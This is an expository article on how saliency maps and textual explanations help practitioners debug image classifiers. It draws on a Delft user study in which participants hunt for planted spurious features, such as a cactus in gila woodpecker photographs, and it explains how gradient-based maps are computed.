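# Visual and textual explanations for debugging image models: what practitioners prefer and how the medium affects expert feedback

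## Bugs in image classifiers and two ways to explain them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as bird species. Classifiers make mistakes, and some of their correct answers are based on the wrong part of the picture. Practitioners, the people who build and debug these models, can use visual explanations, which mark the pixels behind a prediction, and textual explanations, which describe in words what the model used. Practitioners often know little about the subject of the images, so they may also need corrections from a domain expert, such as an ornithologist or radiologist, who need not know any machine learning.

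### How a classifier learns the wrong thing

To build a classifier that tells cows from camels, a developer collects correctly labeled images instead of writing rules, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, describe this in terms of functions. The developer wants a function *f* that returns "cow" for any picture of a cow, whatever the weather or scenery. The algorithm finds another function, *f\**, that agrees with *f* on the training images. Infinitely many functions do that, and the developer has only limited control over which one the algorithm finds. Most photos of cows show them on grass and most photos of camels show them on sand, so a function that relies on the background fits the training data well but fails on a cow in the desert.

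Bell and Wang also describe a model that researchers trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The researchers found that it relied on a metal token that technicians lay on the patient before taking the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, and its position helped to predict how common the disease was.

Developers evaluate a model on a test set of labelled images that were held out from training, and tabulate the results in a confusion matrix. Each row is a true class and each column is a predicted class. Suppose a test set has 50 photographs of gila woodpeckers, and the model labels 40 of them correctly and 10 as hairy woodpeckers. The gila woodpecker row then has 40 on the diagonal, which counts correct predictions, and 10 in the hairy woodpecker column.

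*How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2022), a study from Delft University of Technology, had 18 practitioners debug a classifier for ten bird species in which the researchers had planted bugs. Every training photograph of a gila woodpecker contained a cactus and no other training photograph did, so the model learned to recognise the bird by the cactus. Some of the test photographs had no cactus.

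A failure is wrong behaviour by the model, and a bug is its cause, in this case the choice of training photographs. When the model misnames a gila woodpecker without a cactus, the failure is explicit because it appears off the diagonal of the confusion matrix. When the bird is on a cactus, the model names it correctly but for a bad reason. This failure is implicit because the matrix records it as a correct prediction. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), a paper on detecting such cases, notes that it is hard to tell whether a high-performing model is robust or merely "right for the wrong reasons".

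The cactus is a spurious feature, one that correlates with a class in the training data but does not define it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes two origins for such correlations. Some exist in the world, as waterbirds spend more time near water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird photographs carry a photographer's signature. The cactus correlation has elements of both, since Gila woodpeckers are desert birds but the researchers made the match between bird and cactus perfect. Training did not penalise a model for using the cactus, because a label names the bird without indicating which features identify it.

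Whether a feature counts as spurious is partly a judgement about the task. Bell and Wang reviewed 65 papers and found four standards in use: relevance to the task, generalisation to new data, likeness to human practice, and harm. The cactus fails on relevance because it is not part of the bird, and on generalisation because the woodpecker can also be photographed elsewhere, such as on a garden fence. Likeness to human practice is less clear, because birdwatchers do use habitat as a clue. Balayn and colleagues call the relevance of the cactus ambiguous. Backgrounds can also be useful. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives the example of a spectacled bear with its facial markings partly hidden, where the surroundings help to identify the animal. It also gives the example of a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow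 wrongly suggests a snow leopard. A practitioner who discovers that a model uses the background therefore still has to decide whether this is a bug.

### Debugging, step by step

Balayn and colleagues take their account of debugging from software engineering. After someone notices a failure, debugging has four steps: gather context and form a hypothesis, set up a way to check it, run the check, and apply a correction.

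In the woodpecker example, a practitioner might start from the confusion matrix, see that some gila woodpeckers are labelled as another species, and compare those photographs with the correctly labelled ones. The correctly labelled ones all have a cactus, which suggests that the model relies on the cactus. The practitioner can test this by checking how the model labels gila woodpeckers on bare branches and other species on cacti. If the label depends on the cactus, the likely correction is to add training photographs of gila woodpeckers without cacti and of other birds with them. A practitioner who stops at the confusion matrix may instead blame the similarity between gila and hairy woodpeckers and collect more photographs of both, cacti included, which would not fix the bug.

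### One prediction, three explanations

In one example, the model correctly labels a test photograph of a gila woodpecker on a cactus. A saliency map, or heatmap, overlays the image and marks the pixels to which some method attributes the prediction. Here it highlights the cactus but not the bird.

A list of semantic features, each a word or short phrase, can explain the same prediction. For this photograph, the list has one entry, "cactus". If the model had used the bird, the list might have contained "brown body", the feature that distinguishes the species from the white-bodied hairy woodpecker.

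A free-text rationale gives the reason for a classification in one or more sentences, such as "This is a gila woodpecker because it is perching on a cactus." In *Generating Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016) built an early system that wrote such rationales for 200 species of North American birds. They preferred sentences to lists of attributes partly because lists require costly expert annotation and must be revised whenever a new class is added.

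Their system generated sentences with a language model that received features of the image and the class the classifier had predicted. The language model learned from people's descriptions of the birds, and during training it was rewarded when a second program could guess the species from the sentence alone. This training produced sentences that fitted the picture and singled out the species, but it never checked which features the classifier had relied on. The sentences can therefore tell a practitioner how the image fits the predicted species, but not which features led the classifier to predict it. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledged this by calling the sentences justifications and reserving the term "introspection" for explanations of how a model arrives at its output.

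A system of that kind could explain the cactus-dependent model's prediction with the sentence "This is a gila woodpecker because it has a brown body." Gila woodpeckers do have brown bodies, but the model relies on the cactus, so a practitioner who believed the explanation would leave the bug in place. The explanation might even be wrong about the picture, since *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)* (2017) points out that earlier systems could not ensure that the attributes they mentioned were present in the image.

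### Medium and scope

Explanations differ in medium, which can be pixels or words, and in scope. A local explanation concerns a single prediction, while a global one summarises many predictions or a whole class. Some scopes fall in between, such as all the images in one cell of the confusion matrix. Medium and scope vary independently, as these invented explanations of the woodpecker model show.

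| | Local: one photograph | Global: every photograph labelled "gila woodpecker" |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | A saliency map with the cactus lit up | A sheet of the image patches that recur across saliency maps, mostly pieces of cactus |
| Semantic features | "cactus" | "cactus", in 80% of the photographs |
| Free-text rationale | "This is a gila woodpecker because it is perching on a cactus." | "The model predicts this species mainly when there is a cactus in the picture." |

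Studies often change the medium and the scope of an explanation at once. In the Delft tool, the saliency maps were local, and the global explanations used only semantic features. Someone who preferred the maps to the ranked lists of features may have preferred images to words, or an explanation of one photograph to a summary of hundreds. Only a comparison within one column of the table, such as a saliency map with the semantic features of the same photograph, isolates the effect of the medium.

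### Faithfulness

The brown-body sentence lacks what Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They wrote about language models, but the distinction also applies to image models. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) uses it for models that handle pictures and text together, and warns that a faithful explanation need not contain a good argument for the right answer. For this model, "because of the cactus" is a faithful explanation even though it is a poor argument.

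People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Asking participants whether a saliency map seems right therefore measures plausibility. A better test is to remove the parts of the input that the map marks as important. If the map of the woodpecker photograph is faithful, covering the cactus should change the prediction, and covering a region that the map leaves dark should have little effect. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will pass such tests on every input, since an explanation simplifies the model and must leave out some information. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model or kind of input.

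### Pictures and phrases in one space

Tools that attach words to images, or find images from words, often use a shared image-text embedding, which represents pictures and phrases as vectors (lists of numbers) in the same space. The best-known model of this kind is OpenAI's CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. A training batch of *N* matched pairs has *N*² possible pairings. Training raises the similarity of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the other *N*² − *N*, until a photograph of a cactus lies close to the phrase "a photo of a cactus" and far from "a photo of a boat".

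The measure of closeness is cosine similarity. For an image vector *x* and a text vector *y*,

$$\operatorname{sim}(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by their lengths, so only direction affects the score. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still presents CLIP's objective in these terms.

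With such a space, a practitioner can type "cactus" and retrieve the photographs nearest to the word. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, extend this search to the components of a model. For each neuron, they collect the image patches that activate it most strongly, average the patches' CLIP vectors, and compare the result with a phrase's vector. Because CLIP is separate from the model under investigation, a high similarity between a photograph and "cactus" is evidence that the photograph contains a cactus, but it does not establish whether the bird classifier used the cactus.

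### Four outcomes that come apart

A study of explanations can measure preference, meaning which explanation people choose or rate higher. It can count the bugs people find, which is easiest when the researchers already know what the bugs are, as they did in Delft. It can record how often people agree with the model, and agreeing with a wrong answer is known as over-reliance. It can also test faithfulness, which needs no participants. Researchers are tempted to measure whichever of these is easiest and hope that a good result on it means good results on the others.

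Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, found that people may prefer an explanation that is less helpful for catching an AI's errors. They showed 65 participants photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer and explained it with either a list of the ingredients it had recognised or four pictures of meals it treated as similar. Each participant saw both kinds of explanation. Participants trusted the AI that listed ingredients more, and 63% preferred it. But when the recommendation was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the pictures and only 48% with the list, following the AI's error the rest of the time. When the AI was right, they did about equally well with either explanation.

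Preferences also varied by task. When Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own, 62% preferred the pictures. The researchers suspect that the prediction task forced people to work through the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions could skip that effort and rely on the AI's recommendation.

The experiment shows that a majority can prefer the explanation with which they catch fewer errors. It does not show that pictures work better than words, because the kind of reasoning changed along with the medium. The list required reasoning from general facts about ingredients, while the pictures required comparing cases. The experiment also did not involve saliency maps or debugging.

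Even if an explanation improves users' decisions, it isn't necessarily faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its answer, so they would mislead a practitioner who used them to look for a bug.

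Agreement is the most misleading of the four for debugging. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes plausibility as the power to convince people of a prediction, whether or not the model was correct or the explanation is faithful. When a decision aid is usually right, more agreement with it can mean more correct decisions. But a practitioner who is debugging is looking for cases where the model is wrong, or right by luck, and an explanation that makes every prediction look reasonable hides them.

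Practitioners can miss a bug even when the explanation is faithful. The saliency map that highlights the cactus belongs to a correct prediction, on the diagonal of the confusion matrix, where someone looking for errors has little reason to click. Someone who does open it and knows that gila woodpeckers live in the desert may think the cactus is a sensible clue and not recognize the bug.

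## Which explanations practitioners choose when offered both

Practitioners in the Delft study could debug the bird classifier with saliency maps, semantic features, or both. Seventeen of the 18 preferred the visual explanations, though they used text for particular tasks. The researchers wanted to observe how people debug, not to compare pictures with words, so this result is easy to overinterpret.

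### Building the tool

Balayn and colleagues began with 18 interviews. They showed practitioners a hypothetical model that classifies scenes, along with images it had labelled correctly and incorrectly, and asked how they would decide whether it was ready for use. They also showed them mock-ups of a debugging tool, asked how they would use it, and revised the design after each interview.

Practitioners in the interviews already leaned towards visual explanations, which they were more used to. Only a few insisted on text, which they wanted for consulting domain experts and for searching what the model had learned. Yet practitioners reasoned about failures in terms of semantic features, which involves putting what a highlighted region shows into words. These features were objects such as "cactus", attributes such as "green", combinations of the two, and absences such as "no cactus".

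The researchers call the finished tool a design probe, a working piece of technology given to people to learn how they would use it. Users start mainly from the confusion matrix. Clicking on the cell for gila woodpeckers misclassified as hairy woodpeckers opens four columns of photographs, which show that mistake, the reverse mistake, and the correctly classified birds of each species. Each photograph has a saliency map, and clicking on the map enlarges it and shows the semantic features for that photograph. The tool also ranks the global semantic features for the same four groups, using bar charts because practitioners in the interviews had struggled with numbers.

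Other pages show the global features for the whole dataset, a search form, and a dashboard of the main functions. A "wiki" page lists the features an expert would use to recognise each species. The researchers made the pages independent and told participants they could visit them in any order, to avoid steering anyone towards one type of explanation.

### The sessions and the planted bugs

For the main study, the researchers held 18 one-hour sessions with practitioners who had machine learning experience. Six had developed a computer-vision model once or never, five had done such work for less than four years, and seven had done it for longer.

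All participants were told that an intern at a company had collected photographs from the web of ten bird species, adapted an existing image model to them, and left. Their task was to find out whether the model was ready to help bird lovers identify the birds they see in daily life and, if not, what to improve. Participants thought aloud while the researchers noted which pages they opened and in what order. At the end, participants rated the pages and answered questions.

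Not all the planted bugs involved spurious features like the cactus. For some species, the model learned a feature that was relevant but incomplete.

| Species | Training photographs | What the model learned | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pine grosbeak | Red males only | Red (relevant, incomplete) | Explicit: it mislabels the yellow females |
| Monk parakeet | The only green birds in the set | Green (relevant, incomplete) | Implicit: correct labels from colour alone |
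| Gila woodpecker | The only birds with a cactus | Cactus (spurious) | Explicit: it mislabels birds without a cactus |
| Hooded merganser | Birds on water, as in the test photographs | Water (spurious) | Implicit: correct labels from the water |

The brief also contained a hint of another bug. The intern's pictures came from a web search, but bird lovers would use the system on whatever they came across, so the model might be given photographs unlike its training images.

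A participant earned a full point for identifying a bug and proposing a relevant correction, and half a point for describing the bug well without finding a correction. The researchers wanted to credit only an understanding precise enough to act on.

### How many bugs they found

Participants identified an average of 3.5 bugs with corrections, and experienced ones found up to seven. The researchers counted two-thirds of the participants as having debugged successfully. Several with little computer-vision experience found one bug or none, because they did not know where to begin or what a correction might look like.

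The average probably overstates what people would find alone. Participants first explored freely, and the researchers then discussed four failures with them, so the scores seem to mix unaided discoveries with explanations of failures the researchers had pointed out. Participants needed prompting most for implicit failures. They went to the cells of the confusion matrix with visible errors and often forgot that a class with high accuracy might depend on a bad feature. Some found such cases by luck, when they opened a cell to study an error and noticed that the saliency maps of the correctly labelled birds beside it also highlighted the background.

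Participants also struggled with rare failures. The model had mistaken a single lesser goldfinch for a hairy woodpecker, and only two participants, both highly experienced, could suggest a plausible bug. The others wanted more examples of the same mistake to compare saliency maps. Less experienced participants sometimes dismissed rare errors as not worth the effort. Experienced ones pointed out that an error may be rare only because of how the dataset was built, and can still do harm.

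When participants found a bug, they proposed specific corrections. Five proposed changing the classes, for example by giving male and female pine grosbeaks separate classes, because the model confused the yellow females with American goldfinches. Three suspected a problem with image processing, such as a resolution too low to show what separates two similar species. In the earlier interviews, practitioners had mentioned few types of explanation and proposed vaguer corrections.

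### Pictures first, words for particular jobs

Participants who preferred the visual explanations said that pictures took less mental effort and were faster. A person can glance across a row of saliency maps and see that most highlight the same kind of background, but has to read and compare word lists item by item.

The textual explanations became useful when participants could see which region mattered to the model but could not tell what it was. None of them knew birds. If a saliency map highlights the top of a woodpecker's head, for example, a participant may not see why, or even whether, that patch should matter. The phrase "red crown" names the patch, and the participant can look for that name among the expert features on the wiki page. Participants used the semantic features of single photographs in this way, matching them to the saliency map and then to the wiki.

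One participant wanted to combine existing features into new ones, such as merging "plants" and "leaves" into a broader "green background". According to Balayn and colleagues, only text can support this. The search page already allowed such combinations, but the participant wanted them on the other pages too.

Participants found global lists of semantic features harder to interpret because they did not know the domain and had to learn what the accompanying scores meant. They expected the lists to be easier in a field they knew, where they could immediately picture a feature from its name and sense whether it was a problem. Because they were unfamiliar with birds, they wanted words beside a single photograph, where they could check the word against the picture, but were wary of words in a long list without pictures.

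Most participants with a lot of computer vision experience were reluctant to try unfamiliar types of explanation and relied mainly on saliency maps. One of them found the dashboard nearly enough, saying, "I'm more familiar with its explanations." Less experienced participants moved more easily between local and global explanations and explored more types. But Balayn and colleagues saw no strong correlation between expertise and the categories of explanation people used, so this difference is a tendency in a small group.

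### Which bugs each type exposed

Global lists, which cover the whole dataset, tended to reveal frequent problems. Participants could rank the features by how often they occurred or by how strongly they separated one class from the rest, which brought odd features to the top. Five participants used the lists this way and quickly spotted "cactus" and "water" as suspicious. They also noticed that many of the features were colours, when a good bird classifier should use shape as well. Spotting these problems required no expertise in birds.

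This route also led to implicit failures, because the global list for a class covers both correct and incorrect predictions, and "water" appears in it whether or not the model made any mistakes.

Photographs and saliency maps were better for explaining infrequent failures. For example, the model labelled only one American goldfinch as a pine grosbeak. Participants knew from the global lists that the model used red to recognise pine grosbeaks, but goldfinches are yellow. They could explain the error only by looking at the photograph, where the brightness made the bird look reddish. The global features did not include brightness, so participants could not have found this cause by ranking or filtering them.

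Many participants combined the two. Those who got an idea from a few saliency maps checked it against more maps or the global list. Those who started from the list checked that the feature appeared in individual photographs. Most practitioners in the earlier interviews had skipped such checks. The researchers credit the improvement to the variety of explanations, but participants in these sessions also had a working model to test their ideas on, which the interviewees did not.

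### Confirmation bias and unquestioned trust

The explanations also led people to infer bugs that did not exist. One participant concluded from a few images that the model had a colour bias for most species. This participant then treated photographs of other species as confirmation, and did not work out which colours caused trouble for which birds or look for other bugs. Several others formed a hypothesis from very few saliency maps, did not verify it, and proposed corrections for the wrong problem. They said afterwards that the global lists could have prevented this.

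Some participants made the subtler mistake of assuming that whatever the saliency map highlighted on a correctly labelled photograph must be relevant, and then treated the features of wrongly labelled photographs as irrelevant. With the cactus model, this reasoning reverses the right answer. The cactus is highlighted on the photographs the model labels correctly, so it seems relevant, and the parts of the bird that the model used instead when it failed seem irrelevant. Participants reconsidered after the researchers warned them about this assumption.

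Global lists could also mislead participants. A striking feature might occur in so few images that participants could learn almost nothing about the class from it. Participants also liked to compare two species at a time, but a feature that separates gila from hairy woodpeckers may matter little to the model across all ten species. Only one participant recognised this limitation, and worrying about it then hindered them, because every possible correction seemed likely to create a new error elsewhere in the matrix.

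Few participants asked where the explanations came from. Two of the 18 asked how the tool computed its saliency maps, and none suggested that some of the highlighted pixels might be noise. Four questioned whether the global lists were faithful to the model, with good reason. Crowd workers produced the semantic features by describing the regions that the saliency maps highlighted, and a worker who writes "red crown" cannot know whether the model responded to the colour, shape or texture of that region. The phrase is more specific than the evidence supports, but that specificity made it useful to people who did not know birds.

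### How far the preference can be trusted

Chance alone is unlikely to explain why seventeen of the eighteen participants preferred pictures. If they were a random sample, the true share of practitioners who prefer pictures would probably be above 70%, but the researchers recruited them through their own networks, professional social media and the contacts of the first participants.

The larger problem is that every participant had the maps, the words, the search page and the wiki, so the score of 3.5 reflects the whole tool. It cannot show whether people with saliency maps alone would have found more bugs than people with semantic features alone. The study measured preference and counted bugs but did not relate the two. The participants' claim that pictures are faster is plausible, but it also rests on what they said in the sessions rather than a timed comparison.

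The layout may have favored the saliency maps, which appeared as soon as a participant opened a cell of the confusion matrix, while the semantic features of a photograph required another click. The semantic features also depended on the maps, because crowd workers described only what the maps had highlighted. If a map missed a region that the model used, the features missed it too. Participants were therefore comparing something closer to a picture and its caption than two independent accounts of the model. They might have used textual explanations more or less often if the text had drawn on its own source of evidence.

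Three of the seven highly experienced participants did not want to look at the model's features at all, and each found fewer than two bugs. One was interested only in "unknown unknowns", errors that a model makes with high confidence. The researchers left these three out of their plots, reasoning that the participants' idea of debugging did not match the tool. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how people use explanations, but it leaves four people to represent the most experienced practitioners in the plotted bug counts. It also leaves out a third preference, debugging without either kind of explanation.

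People may instead choose saliency maps because they have used them before, as the remark about the dashboard suggests. Balayn and colleagues' comparison with Gamut, an earlier tool for models that use tabular data, also points to familiarity. With Gamut, people with more expertise in explanations used a greater variety of them, the opposite of what happened with the birds. The researchers suggest that practitioners who work with tables already know both textual and global explanations, while even computer vision experts have had little practice with either.

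Familiarity probably does not fully explain the preference for pictures. All but one participant preferred them, including at least five of the six who had hardly ever built an image model and so had had the least opportunity to form a habit. Two participants also asked for a global explanation made of pictures, in which the software would group similar highlighted patches from many photographs. The tool did not offer this, so they could not have been used to it.

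Finally, none of the participants knew much about birds. The researchers chose them this way for consistency and relied on the wiki to supply the missing knowledge, but participants used it unevenly. Two of them correctly worked out that body colour separates gila from hairy woodpeckers but never opened the page on pine grosbeaks, where they would have read that males and females differ in colour. A practitioner who had worked with bird photographs for years might need fewer captions and get more from the global lists, as the participants predicted. The preference may also not hold for domain experts, since clinicians have leaned the other way, towards text.

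### Explanations in everyday debugging

*Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) examines what practitioners turn to unprompted, rather than what they choose when a tool offers every option. The study interviewed 18 practitioners from 17 companies and public organisations. All had worked in industry or the public sector for at least three years, on problems ranging from X-ray diagnosis to airport luggage screening. The interviewers described a model that tells blind people which room they are in, and asked how the practitioners would decide whether to deploy it. They showed examples of explanations only towards the end, to anyone who had not brought them up.

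These interviews involved the same number of people and the same scene-classification task as the interviews behind the bird tool, so the two sets may overlap, and agreement between the papers is not independent confirmation. The practitioners also drew on their own projects to discuss a hypothetical case, but did not debug their own models under observation.

Saliency maps were almost the only explanations the practitioners used. One person also mentioned t-SNE, a technique that arranges images on a plane so that similar ones lie close together. Some practitioners who had no experience with explanations said they wanted something that highlights the important part of an image, unaware that saliency maps exist.

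Balayn and colleagues found that practitioners used the maps in four ways. They used them to find problematic features and the data bugs behind them, which was the only use that non-experts mentioned. Experts also judged from the overall shape of the maps whether a model had learned anything general. One took very small highlighted areas as a sign of overfitting, and cared more about the look of the map than about the objects in it. Some practitioners reviewed a random batch of maps as a last check before deployment. Most showed the maps to other people, such as clients, to explain which parts of an image the model relied on.

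Two of these uses help explain why saliency maps are so popular with practitioners. A map shows the shape of the highlighted area, while a list of semantic features would name the same object whether the map covered all of it or only a few pixels. A picture is also easy to show to a client. But a map that persuades a client may not help find a bug, and when practitioners are asked which explanation they prefer, their answers will reflect both purposes.

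Some practitioners did not think the content of saliency maps was worth studying. One objected that it is hard to know what the model should highlight, since a table belongs in a dining room but can also stand in a kitchen. Another stopped looking at the maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. Experts commonly tried other model designs and training settings first and examined the content of the images as a last resort. Several practitioners accepted odd features as long as the predictions were right, which amounts to deciding not to look for implicit failures.

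A few practitioners did want text. They wanted to ask whether a model had picked up a known source of error, such as a pacemaker in an X-ray, and to get summaries of which objects appear across many images. One wanted to divide 25 mislabelled images of dining rooms into smaller groups that could be described in a phrase, such as "dining rooms with a kitchen in the background".

Wanting textual explanations did not always mean knowing how to use them. When interviewers showed experienced practitioners an unfamiliar kind of global textual explanation, only half could imagine how they would use it. Those with little experience of computer vision had the same difficulty with saliency maps. This is some of the better evidence that familiarity matters, because people struggled to see a use for whichever kind of explanation was new to them, whether visual or textual.

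### Preferences in more recent studies

Later surveys are consistent with this pattern but don't test it directly. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Twenty-four had used feature attribution methods, which include saliency maps, ten had used concept-based explanations, and eight had used explanations produced with a large language model. Respondents could give more than one reason for choosing a method. Eighteen cited ease of use or good documentation, sixteen cited the method's popularity, and only ten cited rigorous research behind it.

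Those answers suggest that a method's convenience and reputation strongly influence what people choose, as the familiarity explanation would predict. But they cannot establish that this is true of practitioners who work with image models. About 70% of the respondents worked in academia, the survey covered all kinds of data, and feature attribution can mean either a heatmap on a photograph or a ranked list of named variables from a table.

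Some practitioners also still trust explanations without checking them. Fifteen of the 34 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Yet 26 said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

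Smaller studies have compared tools or ways of interacting with them. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), people worked with static or interactive explanations of a bird classifier. They clearly preferred interactive overlays to static displays for learning about the species, but their ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly. Twelve participants found it overwhelming to edit the image and watch the explanation change, with 64 possible versions to explore. People still used these edits to clear up confusion about the static explanations, so the edits, like the word lists in Delft, were useful even though people did not enjoy them.

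*HiBug2* (2025) describes a tool that sorts a model's errors into groups of images with shared visual attributes and adds descriptive tags to them. Four practitioners tried the tool on a classifier of bear species, and all four preferred it to its predecessor on every criterion, including the usefulness of the groups. The study was small and compared two versions of the tool, so it cannot show whether the preference was due to the images or the tags.

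None of these studies gave practitioners the same explanation as both an image and text and counted the bugs they found with each. *VibE* (2025), which presents a debugging tool based on interviews with model developers, still describes a lack of systematic research on how developers debug in practice. Part of the reason is that few explainability papers test their methods with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% included a user study.

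## What saliency maps reveal about a bug and what they leave out

A saliency map marks the part of the photograph that the model used, so it can expose a bug like the model's reliance on the cactus behind the gila woodpecker. It does not show which feature of that part the model used, such as its colour or shape, because of the way software computes the maps.

### How software computes a saliency map

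A digital photograph is a long list of numbers, giving the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel. A classifier takes this list, *x*, and computes a score *F<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) for each class *c*. The simplest saliency map records how much the score for one class would change if each number changed slightly. This is the size of the gradient:

$$M_{\text{grad}}(x) = \left|\nabla_x F_c(x)\right|$$

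To make the map, software runs the photograph through the network and takes the score for one class, say "gila woodpecker". It then works backwards through the layers to find the derivative of that score with respect to each colour value of each pixel. If increasing one colour value of a cactus pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the derivative is 3. If the same change to a sky pixel raises the score by only 0.001, the derivative is 0.1. The software merges the three derivatives for each pixel into one number and displays the results as a heatmap.

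Gradient maps tend to look speckled, because the score can react sharply to tiny changes in scattered pixels. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by adding random noise to the photograph *N* times, computing the gradient for each noisy copy, and averaging:

$$M_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x F_c(x + n_i)$$

Each *n<sub>i</sub>* is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. The speckles fall in different places on each copy and partly cancel, while regions that matter on most copies remain.

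A gradient can also be close to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Once a photograph contains enough cactus to settle the prediction, slightly more or less cactus makes no difference to the score. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods that Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), deals with this by starting from a baseline image *x̄*, such as a black rectangle, and adding up the gradients as the baseline gradually turns into the photograph:

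$$M_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_c(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

Grad-CAM is the most common method in research with users. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, a review of 68 user studies of saliency maps, found it in 57% of them. It works from a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. By that stage, the network has turned the photograph into a stack of coarse grids called feature maps. Each grid *A<sup>k</sup>* records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight, which is the average gradient of the class score over the grid's *Z* cells, and then adds up the weighted grids:

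$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad M_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \operatorname{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map keeps only regions that count in favour of the class. The software then enlarges the map to the size of the photograph. In a typical network, the map has 7 × 7 cells and the photograph has 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

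### Where, but not what

Suppose one of these grids responds to green, another to curved outlines and a third to feathery texture, and all three are active on a parakeet's wing. Grad-CAM adds the grids together into one number for each location, so the map highlights the wing whether the model relied on the green alone or on all three patterns. A gradient map loses similar information when the software drops the signs and merges the colour channels. It can show that the score is sensitive to a pixel on a bird's head, but not whether a redder head would raise or lower the score.

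The Delft model recognised monk parakeets by their green colour alone. Its saliency map for a parakeet would cover the bird's body, but so would the map of a sound model that used the beak, proportions and plumage. Someone comparing the two maps could not tell which model had the bug. To find out, they would have to change only the colour, for instance by tinting the parakeet blue, and check whether the label changed.

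The cactus is easier to catch because it is in a different place from the bird. Its location alone is enough to make a viewer suspicious, even if they cannot tell whether the model responded to the spines, the green or the vertical outline. Saliency maps are therefore best suited to bugs in which the wrong feature lies outside the object.

A person still has to interpret the saliency map. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) show a photograph that a network correctly labelled "train". The map highlights the lines beneath the train, and they suggest that the network may have learned to recognise trains by their rails. In another photograph, the network wrongly detected a train, and the map highlights edges that merely look like rails. The network may have learned to detect rails or long parallel lines of any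 kind, and fixing each problem would require different new training photographs.

Some features have no location for a saliency map to mark. In the Delft study, one American goldfinch looked reddish because of brightness that affected the whole photograph. A map also cannot mark the absence of a cactus, although practitioners did reason about absent features. In an experiment Müller describes, people had to recognise a scene from only the segments a saliency method had selected. They did this easily when a single object defined the class, but had more trouble when the class depended on how objects were arranged or on the scene as a whole.

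Researchers have known about this gap for years and are still developing methods to close it. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard maps show where a model attends but not what it detects there, and proposes maps with labels such as "yellow beak".

### Which bugs change the map

Adebayo and colleagues planted bugs in models and tested whether saliency maps revealed them. They trained one network to tell birds from dogs using photographs altered so that every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. When they showed the network only the backgrounds, it still gave the label of the animal paired with that background 97% of the time.

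Adebayo and colleagues then compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. On their measure of similarity, identical maps score 1 and random noise scores almost 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. They also used a more lenient target, which gave more weight to the parts of the background highlighted when no animal was present. With this target, all 15 methods scored at least 0.78. The maps exposed the bug, though they seem to have picked out parts of the background instead of marking it evenly.

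Mislabelled training images were harder to detect. The researchers switched the labels on 10% of the training photographs. For each of these, they compared the map from a model that had learned the wrong label with the map from a model that had learned the right one. The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The "where, not what" gap probably explains this. A network that has learned to call a particular dog a bird can still base that label on the dog's pixels, so both maps highlight the dog.

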